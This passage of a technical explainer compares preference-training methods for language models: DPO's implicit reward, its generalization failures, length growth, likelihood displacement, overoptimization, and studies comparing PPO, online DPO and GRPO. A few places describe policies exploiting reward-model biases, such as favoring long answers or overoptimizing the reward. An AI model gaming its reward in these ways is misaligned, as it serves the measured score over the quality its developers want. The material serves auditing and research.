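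Small changes may be noise, so Lamparth and colleagues suggest counting a change only if it exceeds its margin of error. But a small test has a wide margin, so it can easily miss a real change. It is safer to decide in advance how large a shift would be acceptable and collect enough responses to rule out anything larger.

If quality falls and no other measured feature changes, the developer can try the correction at partial strength. If quality is then higher than it was with no correction, the full correction was too strong. If no partial strength helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality, and removing it was a mistake.

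Passing all four checks shows only that the correction did not increase the biases the developer measured. Optimization may have moved to a feature nobody tracked. Averages can also hide changes, for example if a policy becomes more confident on medical questions and less confident by the same amount on legal ones.

True quality can only be estimated, because only some tasks have checkable answers, and human and machine judges have their own biases. If the judge favors confident answers, a correction that makes the policy overconfident can look like an improvement.

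## How rewards learned by direct preference training generalize

DPO trains a policy without a separate reward model, but the policy still defines an implicit reward, which can misrank unfamiliar responses just as an explicit reward model can. Because the policy is also the final model, some of its failures appear only in the text it generates.

### Scoring responses with a trained policy

To compute the implicit reward of a response, a developer runs the response through the trained policy and the reference policy and adds up the differences in log-probability, token by token:

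$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\Big[\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

*TLRS-DPO* (2026) uses this sum to locate where in a response the policy has moved away from the reference. An auditor can do the same, for example to check whether a correct solution's score came from the decisive step or from a polite opening phrase, whereas a scalar reward model gives only the total.

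Calculating the implicit reward requires both the trained policy and the reference policy, as Zhou and Li note, but the reference policy is not always available. When it is missing, Zang and colleagues set its probability to 1, so the score is the trained policy's log-probability. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the reference policy gives a long, warm reply a log-probability of −60 and a short, blunt one −40, and DPO changes these to −57 and −45. The log-ratios are +3 and −5, so the implicit reward favors the warm reply. Without the reference policy, the scores are −57 and −45, so the blunt reply scores higher, largely because it has fewer tokens.

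Every test that compares responses to the same prompt also works on the implicit reward, including ranking accuracy, controlled edits, the within-prompt correlation with length, and the searches for unlisted failures. Corrections that edit the linear layer don't work, because the implicit reward has no such layer. One can subtract a length effect from the implicit reward, but this doesn't change the policy.

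Tracking the reward during training is also much less informative. The implicit reward, averaged over the policy's own responses, equals $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, so it rises as the policy drifts, whether the responses get better or worse.

### Why implicit rewards follow particular tokens

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) compared explicit and implicit reward models built on three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On test pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, about chance. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit models' accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most. However, the two kinds of model were trained with different learning rates and numbers of passes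 over the data, which may explain part of the gap.

Razin and colleagues removed this difference in their ICLR 2026 paper on implicit rewards. They used the same language model, pairs, loss and training settings, and changed only the scoring formula.

To explain the gap, they worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of a response that was not in the pair. For simplicity, they assumed that the internal states stay fixed and only the last layer learns. For an explicit model, the change in the score of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ is

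$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle$$

Here $h$ is the network's final internal state, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is larger when the model ranks the training pair badly. A new response's score rises if its internal state is more aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected response's. Internal states largely encode meaning, so a response's exact wording has little effect on its score.

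Suppose the chosen response is "yes", the rejected one is "no", and the test pair is "sure" against "never". The state for "sure" is probably more like the state for "yes", so an explicit model learns to score "sure" higher without having seen it.

In an implicit model, the last layer stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and this step changes only the vectors for "yes" and "no". Suppose the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.3, "no" 0.1 and "never" 0.1. In units of the step size, the log-probability of "yes" rises by 0.6 and that of "no" falls by 1.4. The log-probabilities of "sure" and "never" both fall by 0.4, because the probabilities must still sum to one, so the step provides no information about which of those two is better.

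For longer responses, the change is a sum over all combinations of a token in the new response and a token in a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the internal states at the two positions by a coefficient:

$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[\text{same token}]-p_{\text{train}}(\text{new token})-p_{\text{new}}(\text{training token})+\sum_v p_{\text{new}}(v)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$$

The subscripts show the position at which the policy makes its prediction, and the sum measures how much the two predictions overlap. With the probabilities above at both positions, the overlap is 0.36. The coefficient for "yes" with itself is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.36, while the coefficient for "sure" with "yes" is −0.3 − 0.5 + 0.36 = −0.44. Rewarding "yes" therefore pushes "sure" down, because "sure" is a plausible word in the same place. In the one-token example, the rejected response offsets this effect,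 so "sure" and "never" move together. In longer responses, the chosen and rejected texts also differ in their contexts, and a good paraphrase can rank below a bad one.

Razin and colleagues proved a theorem for a simple case in which the internal states are fixed, every training response is a single token, both models can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small. Throughout training, the implicit model is exactly 50% accurate on test pairs of single tokens absent from the training responses, however well the internal states are organized. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every such pair that the widest-margin linear separator of the training pairs ranks correctly. This guarantees little if the internal states don't separate good responses from bad ones.

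Real training changes the whole network and uses long responses, so the theorem identifies a mechanism without predicting the size of its effect.

### Reworded responses and unfamiliar subjects

The first experiment stays close to the theory, although it trains all the parameters. Razin and colleagues started from four small language models and used 80 prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Chosen responses expressed agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and rejected ones expressed disagreement.

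Explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit models fell to 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on new ones. An error rate of about 98% is far above chance, so training had pushed the paraphrases' scores in the wrong direction, as the negative coefficients allow. But the models saw only eight different responses over 50 passes, which makes memorization of particular words more likely.

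The second experiment used ordinary preference data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models was trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of math problems. GPT-4.1 reworded or translated the UltraFeedback test responses. The table gives average ranking accuracy.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
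|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded in English | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Translated into French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Translated into Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math from RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Math from RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Code from RewardBench | 75.4% | 83.0% |
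| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Code from RewardBench | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models averaged 66.5% on the three reworded sets, and the implicit models averaged 60.2%. On unfamiliar subjects, the implicit models scored higher, with 72.0% compared to 62.1% for the explicit models.

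The explicit models led by 10.6 points on the original test responses and by 10.8 points on English paraphrases, so rewording hurt both kinds of model almost equally. Razin and colleagues attribute both gaps to differences in wording, since new test responses always use somewhat different words from the training responses. That explanation is plausible, but the paraphrases add little evidence for it.

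The gap was larger for the models trained on math. Explicit and implicit reward models were both about 97% accurate on their own dataset, but on RewardBench's math pairs the explicit models reached 98.8% while the implicit ones were barely above chance. Razin and colleagues classify the change of dataset as a token-level shift, but the RewardBench pairs come from a different source, so more than the wording may have changed.

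The implicit models' lead on unfamiliar subjects comes entirely from RewardBench. Implicit and explicit models tied on RewardMATH. The theory predicts that explicit models lose their advantage when the subject changes, but not that implicit models overtake them, and Razin and colleagues don't explain why they did. Lin and colleagues, however, found that the implicit model did worse when trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. They did not study math or code in detail, so both results may be right.

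Each test set has only 200 pairs, so the margin of error for a single model is six to seven points. The largest differences are much larger than that, and the explicit model won all 18 comparisons on the English paraphrases. The French result is much less certain.

Explicit rewards did better on familiar kinds of request that were worded in new ways, which fits their lead on RMGAP. A developer can't conclude from these figures that explicit rewards generalize better in every respect.

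### Is generating harder than judging?

A competing explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model both scores and generates answers, so raising the reward of a correct answer also raises the probability of generating it. If writing correct answers is harder than recognizing them, an implicit model would seem to have the harder task.

Razin and colleagues showed that a policy can learn to rank correct answers above incorrect ones without learning to write them. It can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ without increasing the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 0.8 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the factor is about 3,000. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a policy that ranks all answers perfectly may still find one only three times in a million.

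They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt described a network of ten points. The chosen response was a valid route, and the rejected one was not. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 1,000 of these networks.

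The implicit models ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models. But the implicit models did not write a valid route for any training or test network. They made one attempt at each of 1,200 networks, so their success rate is below about 0.25% by the $3/n$ rule.

This rules out the claim that an implicit reward model must learn to generate before it can judge. Razin and colleagues tested two other explanations on an 8-billion-parameter model. An explicit model still did better on reworded responses when it used the internal states of all the tokens, and an implicit model still did worse without the reference policy.

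The Hamiltonian result shows that a policy can have a nearly perfect implicit reward and still be useless at the task, which matters to anyone who plans to use the policy itself.

### Length growth

Researchers noticed early that DPO makes responses longer. Park and colleagues studied this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They found that responses kept growing throughout training but the win rate eventually stopped improving, according to a later paper by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

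Lamparth and colleagues also report that the implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on preference data like the training data, but substantially on responses that the trained policy wrote. An audit that checks for this correlation only on held-out preference pairs can therefore miss it.

Part of the cause is that the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each token in a certain style by 0.02. A 300-token response in that style gains 6 in log-probability and a 100-token response gains 2, although no token in the longer one is better. If the chosen responses in the dataset also tend to be longer, the loss also trains the implicit reward to favor length.

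Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the log-ratio across the policy's own responses could be explained by length alone. Length explained much more of the variation for a policy with 1 billion parameters than for larger ones. It also explained more when a stronger penalty kept the policy close to the reference, so a larger $\beta$ does not reliably reduce the dependence on length.

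DPO also lengthens responses in newer models. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's assistant built on the Qwen3 models, where DPO raised the average response from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens on one benchmark. The developers eventually chose GRPO with a length penalty and a stronger KL penalty. Without these, GRPO also exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers.

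Direct methods have their own remedies for length growth. SimPO, a variant of DPO, replaces the sum over tokens with a per-token average, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents as a direct answer to the problem. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes one method that adds a length penalty to repeated rounds of DPO and another that writes length limits into the prompts. Park and colleagues also add a length penalty to the loss. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this penalty, the length-adjusted win rate improved, but the policy still got worse with too much optimization.

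### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both the preferred and rejected responses become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but they call the displacement catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

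They produced both kinds with a single prompt and one-token responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 in the worst case, but variants such as lowercase "yes" took its place. When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

An invented one-dimensional example shows how this can happen when training can change the internal state. Suppose the last layer places "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2 on a scale from denial to agreement. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state by the difference, −2 − (−3) = +1. The raw scores for the three tokens then change by −3, −2 and +2. "No" has gained 1 on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has gained 5 on "Never".

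The danger is greatest when the chosen and rejected responses are similar, because what they share cancels out and the remaining difference can point almost anywhere. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the CHES score. With $H^+$ and $H^-$ for the sums of the internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, it is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

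A higher CHES score means a greater risk of displacement. In the most serious case, direct preference training meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the damage, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

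The effect extends beyond the training pairs to test data, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of others with a similar meaning, and suggests that interference between many pairs causes the decline. Interference may contribute, but the one-prompt experiments show that the decline can occur without it.

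*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* instead attributes this to a larger gradient on the log-probability of the rejected response. That explanation can't be right as stated. The loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so its gradients with respect to them are equal in size and opposite in sign.

A fall in the probability of the chosen responses can be harmless, depending on which responses gain that probability. Developers often train the reference policy on the chosen responses first, so the policy can hardly move away from the reference without making them less likely. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that win rates first rose as the chosen responses became less likely, then fell.

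### Overoptimization without a reward model

The same team trained policies with three direct methods: DPO, IPO (which aims for a fixed margin) and SLiC (which stops increasing the margin once it is large enough). The policies had 1, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters and learned to summarize Reddit posts, with seven settings of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. With a weak KL constraint, the best checkpoint often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the smallest policy was the most prone. These are old and small models, but the experiment showed that overoptimization still happens without a separate reward model.

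Implicit ranking accuracy was not a useful predictor of the win rate. The two had little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. They were weakly correlated for IPO, but this correlation disappeared among policies of the same size.

The loss in direct preference training does not directly score responses outside the dataset. Suppose a dataset contains only two responses to a prompt, and two labellers disagree about which is better. The loss is lowest when the log-ratios of the two responses are equal. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them can achieve this, but so can one that gives nearly all of its probability to a third response that nobody has rated. In RLHF, the policy would sample the third response and the reward model would score it, though the score might be wrong.

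*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments in which performance declined more for methods that use only a fixed dataset than for those that sample from the current policy. It suggests that the fixed data do not restrain the policy properly. As a remedy, it proposes importance sampling, which gives more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write.

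*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that if a DPO-type loss improves a policy on prompts where the reference was poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference was already optimal. For example, if people prefer one answer to another 69% of the time and the reference policy already writes the two in that proportion, the DPO loss still falls until the implicit reward margin between them reaches 0.8. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, that multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by about 3,000, so the policy almost never writes the second.

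Whether this is harmful depends on the developer's aim, since a developer may want the majority's answer every time. The optimum of RLHF with the same reward has the same property, so it is not specific to methods that skip the reward model. Hu and colleagues propose a different loss that preserves the original proportions.

### Auditing the policy itself

A developer can reject an explicit reward model before training any policy on it. DPO trains the reward and the policy together, so the developer has to audit the reward during and after training, on responses the policy generates.

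The developer should save several checkpoints during the first pass through the data, starting well before a quarter of it has been used, and sample responses to held-out prompts from each checkpoint and from the reference policy. Independent judgments of these responses show when quality starts to decline. The developer can plot quality against KL divergence instead of making the usual comparison of quality with reward. Length, expressions of doubt and agreement with mistaken users should be measured the same way as after reinforcement learning.

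To check for displacement, the developer should take two further measurements. The first is the average log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses in held-out pairs, which takes little compute to record at every checkpoint. If the chosen responses are becoming less likely, the developer should sample new responses to those prompts and read what has replaced them. The second is the refusal rate on unsafe requests before and after training, even if the preference data were meant to increase it. CHES scores can flag risky pairs before training, but the developer has to examine the policy's responses to tell whether the displacement did harm.

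The implicit reward needs a separate audit if the developer plans to score responses with it, for example to label new pairs for another round of DPO. The most important checks are paraphrase tests and the within-prompt length correlation on the policy's own responses. Lin and colleagues ran two such rounds with a 2-billion-parameter policy. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 reached 13.9% when an explicit reward model labeled the pairs and 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

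## Which training route gives the better model

Malik and colleagues' PPO runs showed that a more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better policy. The explicit reward's advantage on reworded responses is therefore not enough to show which route gives the better policy. To find out, someone has to train a policy by each route and compare the two policies' responses.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

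Both policies should start from the same model and learn from the same preference pairs, and any reward model should learn from those pairs alone. If a DPO policy trains on 60,000 pairs and PPO uses a public reward model trained on millions, PPO may win only because of the extra data. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a new way to train a policy with a reward model, notes that comparing its method with DPO doesn't give both methods the same information, because DPO has no explicit reward model. It recommends a comparison with PPO that uses the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses.

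Tuning effort matters as much as data. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 34-billion-parameter code model that solved 38.6% of a set of introductory programming problems within five attempts. A basic version of PPO lowered this to 18.0%. PPO reached 44.4% after they normalized the signal it computes from the rewards, used much larger batches and let the reference policy slowly follow the policy being trained.

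The remaining difference, which is harder to control for, is that PPO trains on fresh responses while ordinary (offline) DPO does not. A developer who only wants the better finished model can leave this difference in, as long as they account for the extra compute. But if PPO then does better, the cause could be the separate reward model or the fresh responses. Online DPO helps to separate these two causes because it applies the DPO loss to fresh responses labelled by a reward model.

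### The 2024 comparisons

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran one of the more careful early comparisons of the two methods. They trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each of five preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO against a reward model fitted to the same pairs. The PPO runs also used the prompts from that dataset. Across 11 benchmarks, PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by a mean of only 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered far more, since the DPO averages ranged from 54.7 to 61.0.

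PPO can also use prompts for which nobody has collected preferences. When Ivison and colleagues trained on GSM8K prompts with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on that benchmark rose from 46% to 62%. But adding math and code prompts to a general mixture didn't help overall. With Llama 3 8B as the starting point, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO with the large reward model averaged 65.8, but using the mixed prompts lowered PPO's average to 58.9, below the 61.3 from before preference training. Ivison and colleagues write that DPO did better than PPO on Llama 3, but it outscored only one of their three PPO runs.

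Xu and colleagues found larger differences. They also tested an iterative form of online DPO, which repeats the cycle of writing, labelling and training. The table shows some of their results.

| Test | Before | Offline DPO | Online DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety dataset, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
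| Safety dataset, relative helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems solved | 38.6% | n/a | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The programming results aren't evidence about learned reward models, because test cases supplied the rewards for PPO and the labels for online DPO. They do show that DPO can fail badly, since the offline DPO policy wrote meaningless fragments of code after one pass through the competition data.

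In the safety comparison, part of the helpfulness gap between PPO and offline DPO comes from the choice of data. The offline DPO figures in the table match a run for which Xu and colleagues had removed all pairs with two safe responses, which are the pairs that teach helpfulness. With those pairs included, DPO scored +2.46 on helpfulness, higher than PPO in the table, but only 80.8% of its responses were safe. PPO still did better when it started from a model with the same additional safety training, scoring +4.47 on helpfulness with 99.6% of its responses safe.

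### A near tie in RewardBench 2

The PPO runs by Malik and colleagues also allow a newer comparison with DPO. Ai2 had trained Tulu 3 8B DPO from the same starting model on the same preference data. On the nine evaluations, the starting model averaged 54.1, Tulu 3 8B DPO averaged 60.3, and the best PPO run averaged 60.7.

That lead of 0.4 points is too small to mean much. The PPO figure is the best checkpoint over several settings, which tends to inflate it. The DPO figure comes from one released model, which its developers may also have picked from several runs. The DPO policy scored within the range of the nine PPO policies whose reward models matched the starting model and prompts, and it beat all five whose reward models did not. Using a separate reward model can therefore leave a developer with a weaker policy than DPO would have produced.

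### How much comes from fresh responses

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, designed an experiment in which offline and online training differed only in the training pairs. They trained small Pythia language models to summarize Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same human preferences. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected responses. Both routes used the DPO loss with identical settings and the same number of steps. They also spent a lot of time tuning offline DPO, and its scores were well above those in earlier papers.

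Online DPO won clearly with GPT-4o as the judge. In repeat comparisons with smaller shares of the preference data, its win rate stayed 10 to 12 points higher. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and that round needed no new human labels.

This result is puzzling because the reward model's labels derive entirely from the original pairs, so they can't add information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues therefore doubt that fresh responses have value in themselves. They nearly tripled the number of training prompts, with new responses and labels for each, and the win rate barely improved. This experiment shows that more fresh responses add little once there are enough of them, but it doesn't test whether old responses would have worked as well.

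Another of their experiments suggests that they would not. Swamy and colleagues replaced the human preference data with pairs written by the starting policy and labelled by GPT-4o, so offline DPO was also training on the policy's own responses. A round of online DPO from the starting policy then did only about as well as offline DPO. GPT-4o was also the judge, which may have helped offline DPO because it trained directly on GPT-4o's labels. A further round of online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy, still raised the win rate. By then the policy had changed, so the original responses were no longer typical of it.

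*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varied how often the model that writes the responses receives the latest weights from training. It receives them at every step in online DPO and never in offline DPO. Online DPO and the intermediate settings all beat offline DPO by a wide margin, both on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Regular updates thus gave most of the benefit even when the responses were a few steps out of date. However, longer gaps between updates could make training unstable, and online DPO's response lengths collapsed on the checkable tasks when the reference policy stayed fixed.

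In the dialogue test by Xu and colleagues, online DPO closed about 60% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's responses beat offline DPO's by 42% to 30% and online DPO's by 36% to 28%. Much of PPO's lead over offline DPO therefore came from fresh responses labeled by a reward model rather than from PPO itself. Hu and colleagues note that many papers favoring online training also find DPO useful when it runs online or in repeated rounds.

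The quality of the labels matters as well as the freshness of the responses. Lin and colleagues got a better policy from explicit reward labels than from implicit ones. Swamy and colleagues also found that an explicit reward model was better than a DPO policy's own implicit reward at picking the best of several summaries, though picking with the implicit reward could still improve on the policy's ordinary output.

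### GRPO against online DPO

Once a reward model is labelling fresh responses, the choice of training algorithm seems to matter less, and published results disagree on which algorithm is better. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports slightly better results for online DPO than for GRPO on both kinds of task, with offline DPO well behind both.

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found that GRPO gave better overall results than online DPO or PPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reason before answering everyday requests, using the same Skywork reward model and 7,500 real user prompts for all three algorithms. For a version of Llama that had first learned the reasoning format from examples, GRPO raised the average on three chat benchmarks from 19.4 to 44.0. Reasoning before the answer helped with all three algorithms.

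All of these methods need a reward model or an automatic checker, so neither result helps decide whether to train a reward model. The results suggest that a developer who already has either can use the DPO loss without getting a much worse model. Which algorithm works best in a particular project may depend on tuning.

### Is checking easier than writing?

Much of the gain comes from fresh responses, but that doesn't explain why a reward model can label them usefully when DPO had the same preference data. Swamy and colleagues first proved that under ideal conditions there should be no gain. If the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as DPO's implicit reward, both training stages reach their exact optimum, and the language model can represent the best DPO policy, then RLHF and DPO give the same policy. This holds no matter how few preference pairs there are or how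 poorly they cover the possible responses. The last condition isn't needed in a version without a reference policy, where a bonus for variety replaces the KL penalty.

In practice the two routes give different policies, so at least one condition must fail. Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. If so, the reward model learns a fairly simple rule for good summaries, and reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search all policies.

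A second theorem makes this precise. If training restricts the reward model to a set of simple functions, RLHF finds the policy that best fits the preference data among the policies that are optimal for some function in that set. The theorem requires that the language model can represent the exact optimum for the learned reward, and that the best-fitting policy's implicit reward also belongs to the set. It doesn't prove that real reward models are simple, or that the restricted search gives a better policy.

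The difference in difficulty comes from the way a language model writes. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token before the rest exists. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, describe what the optimal policy must encode about an unfinished response $y_{\le t}$:

$$q(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\Big]$$

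The average covers all the ways the reference policy might finish the response. Suppose an opening sentence leads equally often to responses with reward 1 and reward 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The opening then has a value of 0.93, close to the better ending's reward of 1. The policy needs such a value at every token, and the value depends on how likely the reference policy is to produce each ending as well as on the reward.

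Swamy and colleagues tested their explanation on two tasks where writing should be about as easy as judging. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and online DPO raised the offline policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the second, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary appears, in the same order, in the model's summary. A judge would need to know the human summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement on this task.

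Both results fit the explanation, but they fit others too. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than long ones, so the original pairs may cover most of what the policy would write, and fresh responses would then add little. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model scored new responses without access to the human summary, so its labels may just have been inaccurate, and no algorithm gains much from inaccurate labels.

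Their other evidence is that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries about as well as larger ones, as expected if summaries are simple to judge. But noisy human labels could produce the same pattern by limiting the accuracy of every reward model. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues also makes it doubtful that the implicit reward is always poor when outputs are hard to produce, since their policies ranked routes almost perfectly but could not produce one.

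### Which model is too limited

Shi and colleagues explain the conflicting comparisons by which model cannot represent the truth. They assume unlimited preference data drawn from the reference policy, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and exact optimization. They measure each policy by its average true reward minus the usual KL penalty.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the true optimum? | Result |
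|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | RLHF and DPO tie if both can represent the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

When only the policy is too limited, online DPO in some cases can't close the gap with RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate it. When the policy and the reward model have the same limits, online DPO in some cases beats both RLHF and offline DPO, because it concentrates the model's limited capacity on the responses the policy currently writes.

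*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example of a policy too limited to rank three responses correctly. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The published probabilities match a policy with one adjustable number $\theta$, which gives the responses probabilities in the ratio $e^{\theta}:e^{-\theta}:1$. At $\theta=0$ all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. A negative $\theta$ makes the best response more likely, but it also ranks the worst response above the middle one.

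In one dataset, 50 of the 60 pairs compared the first response with the third. Labellers usually prefer the first, so DPO raised $\theta$ to 0.40. The best response became the least likely, and the average reward fell to 0.895. A reward model with a separate score for each response could learn the rewards 1, 2 and 0 from enough labels, whatever the mix of pairs. Reinforcement learning with $\beta=1$ would then move $\theta$ to about −1, giving an average reward of about 1.42.

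With equal numbers of each pair, DPO also moves $\theta$ in the right direction. But if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, it stops at a $\theta$ of about −0.43, where the average reward is about 1.17. It stops there because it fits the preference probabilities of all three pairs as closely as $\theta$ alone allows, rather than maximizing the reward.

A developer can't tell which row of the table applies, because nobody knows the true reward. Shi and colleagues expect the policy to fall short more often than a reward model of the same size, since the policy has to learn the value of every unfinished response. But a reward model is often much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion, so a developer can't rule out the third row either.

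Their experiments confirm the pattern on a small scale. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and treated an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward, RLHF beat online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but used a reward model with most layers frozen, online DPO did better. Because these set-ups imposed the limits that the theory describes, the results provide little evidence about which limit matters in a large modern model.

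### When preference data are scarce

With limited data, the explicit reward model can have an advantage even if both models could represent the truth. Shi and colleagues prove this for responses of exactly two tokens. The reward depends on the first token through $d$ features, of which only $k$ matter, and the part that depends on the second token is already known. With $n$ preference pairs, the squared errors in the learned reward differences then scale as

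$$\text{explicit reward: at most}\;\frac{k\ln d}{n},\qquad\text{DPO: at least}\;\frac{d}{n}$$

The policy does not benefit from the reward's simplicity because the values of unfinished responses combine the reward with the reference policy's probabilities. If $k = 50$ of $d = 1{,}000$ features matter, $k\ln d$ is about 345, so the explicit reward model needs roughly a third as many preference pairs as the policy does, ignoring constants.

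The theorem shows no advantage for a reward model trained by the practical method that Shi and colleagues analyze. Its bound for the explicit model requires a search over subsets of features that is usually too slow to run. For the practical method, they prove only an error bound of $\sqrt{k\ln d/n}$. The DPO bound applies only when $n$ is at least on the order of $d^2$, about a million pairs in the example, and whenever it applies, $\sqrt{k\ln d/n}$ is larger than $d/n$. The theorem also doesn't extend directly to responses of three or more tokens.

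The experiments are more encouraging for explicit reward models. Shi and colleagues trained both kinds of reward from the same GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, and the explicit one learned more from small samples, whether the labels were about safety or overall quality. The gap between the finished policies doesn't necessarily grow when data are scarce, though. In the summarization experiments by Swamy and colleagues, online DPO's lead stayed roughly the same as they reduced the number of pairs.

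## What a separate reward model costs and how to decide

In published comparisons, the advantage of training with a separate reward model ranges from less than one benchmark point to 10 or 12 points of win rate. Whether that gain is worth the cost depends on the project. Little of the cost comes from the reward model itself, and most comes from sampling responses, training the second network that PPO requires, and employing people to label data and test and maintain the system.

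### Networks in memory

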